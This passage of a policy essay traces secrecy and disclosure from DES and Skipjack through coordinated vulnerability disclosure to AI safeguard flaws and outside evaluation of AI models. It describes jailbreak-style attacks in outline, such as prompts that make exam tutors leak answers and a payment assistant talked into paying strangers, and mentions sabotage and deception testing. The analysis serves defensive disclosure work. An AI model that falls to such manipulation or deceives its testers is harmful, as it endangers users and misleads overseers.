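Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric soon found a better attack, linear cryptanalysis. It uses simple relationships between input, output and key bits that hold slightly more or less than half the time, rather than differences. Over enough messages, this small bias reveals key bits. Matsui's attack needs about 2⁴³ known texts, according to *On the Complexity of Matsui's Attack* (Junod, 2001). That is a sixteenth of the number for differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker only has to know what the messages say, not choose them. Matsui carried out the attack in 50 days using twelve computers, but he produced the encrypted messages himself. Collecting trillions of them from a real target would be much harder.

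IBM's rules gave only partial protection because they limited such biases for each output bit of an S-box but not, as far as Coppersmith could remember, for combinations of output bits. He acknowledged that a stronger rule would have made DES more resistant. In *An Improvement of Davies' Attack on DES*, Biham and Biryukov later found a third attack that was faster than trying every key, and suggested criteria for S-boxes to resist it. The private review prepared DES well for the attack its reviewers knew about. An open debate about S-box design in the 1970s might have exposed the other two sooner, but there is no way to be sure.

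### The key was the real weakness

Trying every key was a more practical way to break DES than any of these attacks, and good S-boxes do nothing to stop it. Lucifer, the IBM cipher from which DES developed, had a much longer key of 128 bits, and each bit removed from a key halves the search. But Lucifer's S-boxes were weaker. Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version with 24 pairs of texts, while eight rounds of DES took about 16,000 texts.

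Outsiders could debate the key's length openly because it was public. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two Stanford cryptographers, estimated that a machine with a million special chips could search all the keys in about a day. The machine would cost $20 million to build, which worked out to about $5,000 for each key it found. Officials at the standards bureau said their existing machinery would need 17,000 years. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that most of the scientists it consulted considered DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

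That forecast proved correct, but the government kept renewing the standard into the 1990s. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Diffie and Hellman had correctly identified the danger without needing secret information.

Some critics had suspected since 1977 that the NSA wanted a cipher that it could break but companies could not. Strong S-boxes and a short key fit that suspicion, because an attacker with no shortcut has to search the keys, which favours whoever has the biggest computers. They also fit the committee's account, in which IBM agreed that the key was more than adequate for commercial use.

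### Weighing the secret

Secrecy kept differential cryptanalysis out of the open literature from 1974 until about 1990, while Google's quantum circuits stayed secret for only two months. One reason differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longer is that only a few dozen civilian researchers worked on cryptography in the early 1980s. DES was already resistant to the technique, so its users lost little protection by not knowing why.

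The value of those years to the United States depends on whether the NSA used the attack to read foreign messages and whether the Soviet Union or another rival already knew it. Neither has been made public. If Soviet codebreakers had found the attack by 1980, American silence afterwards mainly kept it from people trying to build better ciphers.

Cipher designers who didn't know about differential cryptanalysis produced weak ciphers. The designers of FEAL, a fast cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, described it as better than DES in several respects. After a researcher broke the four-round version, they doubled the number of rounds. Biham and Shamir used differential cryptanalysis to break the new version with about 128 chosen texts, one kilobyte in all. With the same method, they broke a faster, supposedly secure variant of DES in a fifth of a second, using six texts.

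The damage reached American work as well as Japanese, though an intelligence agency might count a weak Japanese cipher as a benefit. Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox, designed a cipher called Khafre and a hash function called Snefru. Biham and Shamir broke the 16-round version of Khafre in about an hour on a personal computer, and the simplest version of Snefru in three minutes. The practical harm was probably modest, because several of these designs were only a few years old when the attack became public, and no criminal is known to have used it against them.

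The loss of trust lasted longer, because for more than 15 years IBM could not prove that it had designed the S-boxes honestly, although the proof was in its own files. Withholding the attack in the mid-1970s was defensible, since the main users were already safe and a rival could have used it against other ciphers, but keeping the design rules from every independent reviewer was much harder to justify. The case for silence also weakened during the 1980s, as more people designed ciphers without knowing about the attack they had to resist. There is no sign that IBM or the NSA ever set a date for reconsidering the decision. The rules were kept secret to conceal the attack, but Coppersmith published them only in 1994, four years after the attack became public.

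## Can a deadline make secrecy temporary, as it does for software flaws?

Secrecy about software flaws now usually has an end date from the start, which the secrecy around DES apparently lacked. People who find a flaw tell the company or volunteer project responsible for the software and warn that they will publish after a fixed number of days. Security researchers call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

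### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that a popular calendar app lets strangers read other people's appointments.

1. She sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and confirms that the flaw is real.
3. The vendor writes and tests a patch, an update that repairs the flaw.
4. The vendor releases the patch, or the deadline passes without one.
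5. She publishes the details, so that users know the risk and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

If the vendor ignores her, she can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between finders and vendors. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case, and contact the vendor themselves.

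Since 2000, CERT/CC has published flaws after 45 days, with or without a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows a different date in special cases, such as when criminals are already exploiting the flaw or the repair means changing an established standard. The security trainer Alan Paller objected in an article carried by Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

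Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. From 2021 until November 2026, it also gave users 30 days to install a patch before publishing, so a flaw fixed on day 20 became public on day 50. An unfixed flaw became public on day 90, though a vendor that committed to a patch within two weeks of the deadline could get a 14-day extension.

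### Why finders set deadlines

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers let vendors choose when a flaw would be published. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). A vendor pays for a patch immediately, while its users bear most of the risk of waiting. A deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry if it believes the finder will publish.

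Project Zero has made that threat believable. Of the 1,927 flaws it handled between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. It published the other 60 without a patch. It also says one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years. There was no comparison group, and Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports that had no deadline, so other researchers' reports may have waited longer.

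Work on a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, sped up after a publication date was planned. Greig (2026) recounts in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that an outside audit raised the flaw in 2024, but the developers disagreed about how to fix it, and work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported this flaw and a related one. Fixing them became the security team's top priority, and patches came out 71 days later. The planned publication date may not fully explain the change, because the August report also made clear how much damage an attacker could do.

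OpenAI does not set a deadline for publishing flaws it finds in other organisations' software. Its policy is usually to publish only with the vendor's consent, much like the approach Google's researchers gave up.

### Announcing a flaw within a week

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announced each report within about a week of making it. The notice would name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but give no technical details (Willis, 2025). Project Zero wanted to help companies that build other people's software into their own products. A phone maker that knew a chip supplier had received a report could ask for the patch and prepare to distribute it.

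Project Zero does not seem to have published an evaluation, but its public lists allow a rough one. The median time to a fix fell from 75 days for flaws on its 2025 list to 42 days for those on its 2026 list. This may not be a real improvement, because the 2026 figure leaves out 50 flaws that were still unfixed on 3 November, and the mix of vendors had changed.

The lists can't show whether fixes reached users sooner. For 46 of the 57 flaws that vendors had dealt with in 2026, Project Zero didn't know when the first user's device received protection. Six other flaws had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android or Pixel products, so public notice had not been enough to make even Google meet the deadline.

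Willis expected the notices to give attackers no material help. That is plausible for a single notice, but together the notices reveal more, creating the kind of attention hazard Bostrom described. On 3 November, 33 of the 44 open reports that had not passed their deadline concerned Apple, and most of those were in software that handles images.

### Embargoes with many members

An embargo is harder to keep when many companies have to work together on a fix. In June 2017 Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors that could let one program read another's private data. The flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, affected most computers and phones. Chip makers, operating-system developers and cloud companies agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018.

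The repairs exposed the secret because Linux developers write their code in public. Outsiders noticed the developers rushing through a large change that slowed computers down and had no convincing explanation. The Register, a technology news site, published the story on 2 January, and the companies and researchers released the details the next day. Project Zero had allowed 216 days, its longest extension.

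Intel later told members of Congress that it had not warned the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke. Even seven months wasn't enough to perfect the repair, and Intel soon had to tell customers to stop installing some of its first updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

The PHP embargo of 2026 also broke down just before its end. Rumours appeared on social media on 19 October, three days before the planned release. Calif then accidentally published a video of its demonstration. The PHP developers' foundation said that Chainguard, a software distributor with an advance copy of the patch, released software containing it on 21 October, a day early. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* describes another leak, by someone who said they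 did not know about the restrictions.

*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026) describes an embargo that held for 69 of its planned 72 days. The developers then released the patches and told everyone who ran PHP to update immediately. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, but the foundation found no working attack among the attempts circulating the night before the release. The embargo did much less to protect people running old versions of PHP, for which the project no longer writes patches.

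Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such arrangements cause leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. OpenAI, which helped coordinate the PHP response, proposes to manage these problems by disclosing flaws in stages. Under the plan, described in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), the software's maintainers first build a fix with whoever found the flaw, then tell organisations that need a head start, followed by governments, other operators and finally the public. Maintainers decide who hears early based on how many people an organisation can protect, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret.

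### Reporting flaws in AI models

In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar system for general-purpose AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Outsiders who found a flaw in a chatbot often had no clear place to report it, and a company could ban or sue them for looking. Longpre and colleagues proposed standard report forms, a legal safe harbour (a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules), and a shared centre that would pass each report to every affected developer.

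Companies have adopted parts of this. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls on AI developers to tell one another about significant risks and how to reduce them. Anthropic also accepts outside reports about its models' safeguards, at a different address from the one for ordinary software flaws. But under its policy, Anthropic keeps "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher has acted in good faith, so a researcher's protection depends on the company they may embarrass. CERT/CC has handled some cases involving several companies. In April 2025 it published a note on two methods that bypassed the safeguards of several companies' chatbots. Nobody appears to run a coordination centre on the scale that Longpre and colleagues described.

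Software disclosure depends on somebody being responsible for the flaw. The calendar app has one vendor, but a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on competitors' models and on hundreds of products built with them. A finder who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed, but telling them all increases the number of people who could leak the prompt.

A deadline also assumes that the vendor can repair the flaw. A programmer can correct the line of code that shows appointments to strangers, but a model has no such line. Its developer can only strengthen the safeguards, and a prompt that used to work 60% of the time might then work 2% of the time. People can disagree about whether that counts as a fix. Silvanovich (2026) says in *Policy and Disclosure* that even for ordinary software, Project Zero often had to write to a vendor several times to agree on whether a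 flaw was fixed. Project Zero no longer makes publication depend on whether the flaw has been fixed.

Finally, users have to be able to get the repair. A company that runs its model on its own computers can update it for everyone at once, which is easier than updating millions of phones. But once a company has published the weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, it can't recall the copies people already have, even if it releases a safer version. For those copies, there may never be a date after which publishing the flaw is harmless.

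### How Anthropic disclosed the HAWK and AES attacks

AI models also find flaws, including in mathematics. In July 2026, Anthropic published attacks on HAWK and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. These were an easy test of disclosure because no system in use needed repair. HAWK, a candidate in a US standards competition, had survived two years of expert review before an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack in about 60 hours. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, which gave them between four and eight weeks' notice. It also sent advance copies of its research to US officials and industry partners. It published both papers on 28 July, when the HAWK result also went to the competition's public mailing list.

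For a small version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The claim was easy for anyone to check because Anthropic released code that demonstrated the attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the code recovers keys within hours from a weakened version that HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge.

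The AES attack would need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it. The model found it in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptography expert, took nearly a month to become confident it was right. Anthropic also consulted academics. Green argues that checking such results is now the bottleneck, because models are better at producing results that look real than results that are. A vendor may therefore have to spend much of the time before a deadline finding out whether a report is true.

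### More flaws than people can fix

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. Anthropic's figures show the strain on people who maintain open-source software.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws Anthropic had reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
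| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of unpatched reports rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of these may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check.

A longer deadline would only delay this problem unless the project also gets more help or receives fewer reports. Suppose a project can fix 10 flaws a month but receives reports of 20. The queue grows by 10 flaws a month, so each month adds another month to the wait. Flaws reported after the first month will miss a 30-day deadline, and those reported after the third month will miss a 90-day one.

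Finders are nevertheless shortening their deadlines, because other people with similar AI models may find the same flaw. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

| Finder | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a patch | A flat 90 days from 13 November 2026, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 |
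| Anthropic | 90 days, with full details 45 days after a patch | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with full details 30 days after a patch |

Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about whether to keep a flaw's details secret after it is patched. Silvanovich argues that waiting no longer serves a purpose, because attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Anthropic still waits so that users have time to update. This delay may hold back less capable attackers, but users can't rely on it for protection.

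Vendors warned Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline could expose users to unfixed flaws, delay fixes for more severe flaws reported by others, or lead some vendors to stop trying to meet it. Rushed repairs can also do damage. Hendrix and Faler link the rush to patch with outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, among others.

A deadline also depends on the finder keeping to it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. The company makes exceptions for flaws that require a change to a technical specification, and these exceptions might cover weaknesses like the cryptographic ones it withheld in December.

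The deadline also starts only when the finder reports the flaw. By 2 November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but only 1,862 of the findings it sent through those firms had reached maintainers. Anthropic attributes the gap to limited capacity, and it tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. This avoids overwhelming maintainers, but it also means that confirmed flaws can stay secret indefinitely while they wait to be reported.

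### A worked embargo for an AI safeguard

In this invented example, a university group finds prompts that make AI tutors give pupils the answers to next month's exams. Three companies run tutors on their own computers. A fourth developer has published its model's weights, and many schools run copies. The group asks a coordinator to manage the embargo, so that neither the group nor the companies decide when it ends.

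| Day | Who learns about it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The coordinator and all four developers | The prompts, their success rates and a publication date, day 30 |
| 7 | Companies that run the open model for many schools | A filter to install, but not the prompts |
| 14 | Exam boards | The fact that the flaw exists and how often it works |
| 21 | An independent tester | Access to the repaired tutors, to try new wordings |
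| 30 | Everyone | The flaw's existence, a general explanation, and success rates before and after the repairs |

Unlike Project Zero, the group doesn't announce the flaw in the first week. Thousands of pupils could start trying different wordings the afternoon they heard, whereas it takes skill to turn news of a flaw in a phone's video software into an attack. The exam boards hear about the flaw on day 14 because they can replace the questions even if the developers fail to repair the tutors.

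The developers agree in advance that a repair counts only if the tester's new wordings succeed less than 1% of the time. A developer that is close to this target on day 30 can have one 14-day extension. When the coordinator publishes, it names the developers that missed the target. If all three developers pass on day 21, the group can publish early.

Other events can shorten the embargo. If pupils begin using the prompts, the coordinator warns schools within seven days, the limit that Google and Anthropic use for software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If someone posts the prompts online, the coordinator publishes its warning and the success rates the same day, because schools then need the information more than pupils do.

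On day 30 the group still withholds the prompts because they will keep working on old copies of the open model. The schools can fix this only by replacing those copies, so the group sets a date to review the secrecy instead of a date to publish. Every six months the coordinator checks how many schools still use the old model and whether the prompts are already circulating. The coordinator releases the prompts once hardly any school uses the old model or the prompts are easy to find elsewhere.

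## Who decides what a vetted reviewer may say?

In the exam-tutor example, schools depend on an independent tester to tell them whether the repairs work. They would have much less reason to trust the tester if the developers could block an unfavorable verdict.

Suppose a company builds an AI assistant that makes payments for a bank's customers, and hires a reviewer to test whether strangers can talk it into sending them money. The reviewer may see everything but publish only what the company approves. In March the reviewer reports that the assistant is safe, and the company puts the reviewer's name in its advertisements. In June the reviewer discovers that the test covered the wrong version. The company refuses to allow a correction, so the advertisements keep running and the reviewer can't withdraw the endorsement.

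A veto also distorts what the public sees across many reviews. If ten companies commission reviews and three go badly, those three companies can refuse permission to publish, and readers will see only the seven good reports. If every company had announced its review at the start, readers would at least notice that three reports were missing.

### Hazards, business secrets and conclusions

A company has good reasons to read a draft before publication, but they don't justify control over everything in it.

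| What the company may want to control | Example from the payment assistant | Who should have the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous details | The wording that persuades the assistant to pay | Someone who understands the hazard and gains nothing from a cut |
| Commercial secrets | The design of an unreleased version | The company, unless readers need the secret to understand a danger |
| Conclusions | "Strangers can talk the assistant into paying them" | The reviewer |

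The categories overlap in practice. An embarrassing failure rate is commercially sensitive, so a contract that simply protects "confidential information" can also give the company control over the reviewer's conclusion.

### Five cryptographers and a secret cipher

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police decode them with legal authorisation. The chip used Skipjack, a classified cipher designed by the NSA. After the long argument over DES, many outsiders were unlikely to trust the NSA's assurance that Skipjack was strong, so the government offered outside experts the details and asked them to report publicly. NIST invited 11 people, who would need a security clearance and could not reveal how the cipher worked, and six of them declined.

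The other five published their verdict in July, in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). They found "no significant risk" that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut, or by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years. They had met for three days in June and three in July, and worked separately in between. They acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many years, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran their own tests on an NSA computer, with help from NSA programmers.

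The outside panel was not fully detached. David Maher was working on an AT&T telephone that would use the chip, Ernest Brickell worked at a government-owned weapons laboratory, and Walter Tuchman had led the IBM team that developed DES. There is no sign that the government dictated the panel's conclusions. But the reviewers declared that Skipjack's structure "must be classified" to protect law enforcement and national security, which was a judgement about policy rather than about the cipher's strength.

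The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, and cryptographers began to attack it immediately. The cipher has 32 rounds, and Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, describe an attack that works if the first or last round is missing. It takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, while Skipjack has 2⁸⁰ possible keys, so it is only slightly faster than trying every key, and nobody could carry it out. It does not extend directly to the full cipher, and more than ten years after the release cryptographers still knew of no attack on all 32 rounds.

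The panel's verdict has therefore held up, but its readers did not learn how small the cipher's security margin was. Biham and colleagues also found that removing three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, which combine strings of bits, made it breakable in seconds on a personal computer. The panel may not have known how small the margin was, because the 31-round attack used a new form of differential cryptanalysis. Researchers studying the cipher openly found this attack within about a year.

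The panel was right about Skipjack, but that is little evidence that it would have caught a bad cipher, because Skipjack had no serious flaw to catch. A panel's approval should count for more if it catches more flawed ciphers. Suppose a reader in 1993 thought there was a 90% chance that Skipjack was sound. Approval from a panel that passes every sound cipher but catches only half of the flawed ones should raise that to about 95%. If the panel catches nine flawed ciphers in ten, its approval should raise it to about 99%.

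Clipper had a serious flaw in a part of the system that the panel had left for a later report. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable police access while keeping the encryption. The chip checked the police-access data with a code that had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could keep trying random data until some passed. Blaze needed a working device to show this, but not the secret design.

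### The Facebook and Instagram election studies

Meta gave outside academics more control over what they published. In 2020 it agreed to work with them to study how its platforms Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Professors Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic team and chose its 15 other members. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta put $20 million into the project but did not pay the academics directly.

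The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In three experiments, changing what people saw in their feeds for three months had no noticeable effect on their political attitudes.

The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who sat through more than 500 hours of meetings. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said that others should not copy it. He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*:

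- The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it, but they never had the raw data on individual users.
- They had to know what to ask for. Meta refused one team data on who follows whom. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the company could have supplied network data of another kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.
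- Meta recommended finishing the experiments first, and its researchers expected those to show the smallest effects. Wagner noted that they were also the quickest to analyse.
- The academics could test changes such as showing the newest posts first, but Meta would not let them invent new features that might reduce polarisation.

None of this required Meta to change the text of the papers. A company can influence a reviewer's conclusions by deciding what the reviewer sees and which results come out first.

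Meta was also free to interpret the results for itself. Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the papers added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the journal *Science* both thought he had overstated the papers' findings. Meta had wanted to publish his statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker objected.

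Clegg maintained that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". Two of them, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), made a narrower defense in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agreed that companies have too much power over access to data, but denied that the project had let Meta control how the researchers coded their variables. The critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that findings are hard to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own ways of classifying content.

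The most damaging criticism came from Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and his colleagues. They found that one experiment took place while Meta was temporarily using a stricter news algorithm, a change the academics did not control, Courthouse News reports. If they are right, the experiment may be weak evidence of how the ordinary algorithm treats untrustworthy news. Bagchi and his colleagues could make this argument in *Science* in 2024 because they did not need Meta's permission to study the question.

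### What AI evaluators may publish

Outside testers of AI models work under different terms. METR, a nonprofit that tests what the most advanced models can do, has published under both strict terms and fairly generous ones.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report, as METR disclosed at the top of it (METR, 2026). METR considers it reasonable for developers to check such reports for technical details they shared in confidence. But a right of approval covers more than technical details, and a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation. METR's disclosure warns readers to allow for this, though they can't know what METR would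 have published without the approval requirement.

Anthropic has given METR more freedom to comment. The company publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews some of them. For the first, a 2025 report on whether a model might sabotage people's work, METR received drafts with and without the redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It could therefore see exactly what would be withheld from the public. The public version of the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, left out five passages that METR had read. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses the redactions as well as the report's argument.

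METR's review of another Anthropic report in May 2026 is better evidence of independence, because it was unfavourable. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the evidence Anthropic gave did not adequately support this. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered too small and too crude to reveal much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

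Anthropic planned to revise its report in response to METR's review. METR published reviews of both the original and the expected revision, and advised readers to use the review of the original. If only the review of the revision were published, a company could correct its mistakes before publication and leave the impression that the reviewer had found none. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also tries to mark every place where evidence readers can't see influenced its conclusions.

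METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment in each of these reviews, so they don't show what would happen if METR decided a model was too dangerous to release. Anthropic also assembles the evidence for METR to criticise, so METR has the same difficulty as the academics at Meta, who could not ask for data they didn't know existed.

In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic printed the advice in its own report on the model. By then Anthropic had a later version that it considered much improved, so the admission was less damaging than it would have been if the problem had remained.

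The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2024 it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential and publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. That May it published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple. Customers could learn that safeguards in general were easy to defeat, but not which product to avoid. The institute has since published results for named models.

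Secrecy can also hide the fact that a review is taking place. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This prevents leaks about forthcoming products, but if the developer later blocked the report, the public would not know the review had taken place.

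### What the rules let companies cut

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish safety policies and summaries of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

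The duty to explain each cut is useful, but SB 53 applies it to the developer's documents. The law does not give an outside evaluator any right to publish a separate account. Because trade secrets are one of the permitted grounds for cuts, a developer can also lawfully remove material that poses no danger.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, apart from cuts that national security law requires. They publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove from these any sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken their safeguards. They also give the AI Office their outside evaluators' reports, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements permit. A company could therefore limit what the AI Office sees by insisting on a strict agreement with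 its evaluator.

### Auditors by the end of December

Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) joined a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the 31st, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

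The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their safety controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring someone to audit them. They also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. None of the dated commitments requires an auditor to publish anything, so each company could decide within weeks, in its contract with the auditor, whether the public ever learns what the auditor found.

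Financial auditing has a remedy for reviewers who can't take back an endorsement. When the auditor of a company listed in the United States resigns, the company must tell investors within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts. The auditor then states in a public letter whether that description is accurate. An AI auditor who resigned under an ordinary nondisclosure agreement might have to leave without saying anything publicly.

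### Terms that would help

An AI company and its reviewer could agree to the following terms before work starts:

1. The company announces the review and names the reviewer.
2. The company has 15 working days to propose cuts to the draft. After that the reviewer may publish.
3. The company may cut only material on an agreed list, such as reusable attack instructions, details of unrepaired flaws and specified trade secrets. Conclusions and failure rates can't go on the list.
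4. The reviewer may say where the company made a cut, which item on the list it relied on, and whether the missing material matters to the conclusion.
5. An arbiter whom both sides have chosen in advance settles disputes within ten working days.
6. The company pays the full fee on fixed dates, whatever the verdict.
7. The reviewer may correct or withdraw the verdict later, and the company must then stop citing it.

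Under a strict deadline, a dangerous passage could become public simply because the company didn't respond in time. The contract can prevent this by requiring the reviewer to leave out anything on the hazard list from the start, and to withhold any disputed passage until the arbiter has ruled. The rest of the report would still appear on time.

Whoever decides what a vetted reviewer may say must be able to judge the hazard and must not be appointed by one side alone. The NSA's voluntary scheme of 1981 failed the second requirement because authors had no say in who sat on the appeals panel.

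A reviewer paid a fixed fee still faces pressure to please a client who might come back. Suppose a reviewer earns $200,000 for each annual review, and a harsh verdict would lower the chance of getting the work in each of the next three years from 90% to 40%. The verdict would cost the reviewer an expected $300,000, more than the fee for the review. A contract for several years would reduce that pressure, as would a shared fund that collected money from all the companies and assigned the reviewers.

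METR goes further by taking no money from AI companies and no donations that their employees make or direct. But it accepts significant free use of their models, and it needs their cooperation to test unreleased ones. A company that disliked a report could still punish METR by refusing access next time.

Companies can draw on an existing standard when they write such terms. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard that METR staff helped develop, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

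### One redaction, done well and badly

Suppose the reviewer of the payment assistant submits this draft:

> In 400 test conversations, the assistant sent money to a stranger 36 times (9%), so the company's claim that it "reliably refuses" is wrong. In 30 of the 36, the tester described the payment as a refund for a cancelled holiday.

The company is right to worry about the second sentence, because a thief could use the trick that afternoon. If it controls the whole text, it might approve only this:

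> In 400 test conversations, the assistant refused to send money to a stranger in the great majority of cases. [Redacted.]

Every word is true, but a reader would probably conclude that the assistant is safe. The company has used one hazardous detail as an excuse to remove the failure rate and the reviewer's criticism. Under the terms above, it could cut only the trick:

> In 400 test conversations, the assistant sent money to a stranger 36 times (9%). In 30 of these, the tester [10 words cut by the company: reusable attack instructions]. We agree with this cut, and it does not affect our conclusion. The company's claim that the assistant "reliably refuses" is wrong.

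A bank that reads this version knows to limit the assistant's payments until the company repairs it. The bank can also see that a single trick caused most of the failures, so one repair might prevent them. Thieves could also get a small hint from the number 30, and the company might ask to remove it. The contract doesn't allow cuts to failure rates, so the company would have to persuade the reviewer or the arbiter that the number is itself an attack instruction.

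## Why do enclaves suit AI weights better than prompts and code?

The bank in the last example can use the failure rate without knowing the trick, which only a thief needs. Statistical enclaves separate results from sensitive material in a similar way. The bakery economist takes out a harmless average and leaves the payrolls inside. A reviewer can likewise study an AI model's weights by running tests on them in the enclave and taking out only the scores. But if she is looking for a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, the finding itself is dangerous, and she can take it anywhere once she has read it.

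### A terabyte and two kilobytes

A model's weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters. A model with a trillion parameters fills a terabyte if each takes one byte, and sending it out over a 10-megabit-per-second line would take about nine days. A 300-word prompt is about two kilobytes, and a reviewer could memorise it. The sizes of the program and the transcripts in this table are rough guesses.

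| Material | Size | Time to leave over a 10-megabit line | Could a reviewer remember it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 9 days | No |
| Weights of an 8-billion-parameter model | 8 gigabytes | Under 2 hours | No |
| 1,000 test transcripts | 10 megabytes | 8 seconds | The most useful passages |
| A program that searches for harmful prompts | 100 kilobytes | Under 0.1 seconds | The idea behind it |
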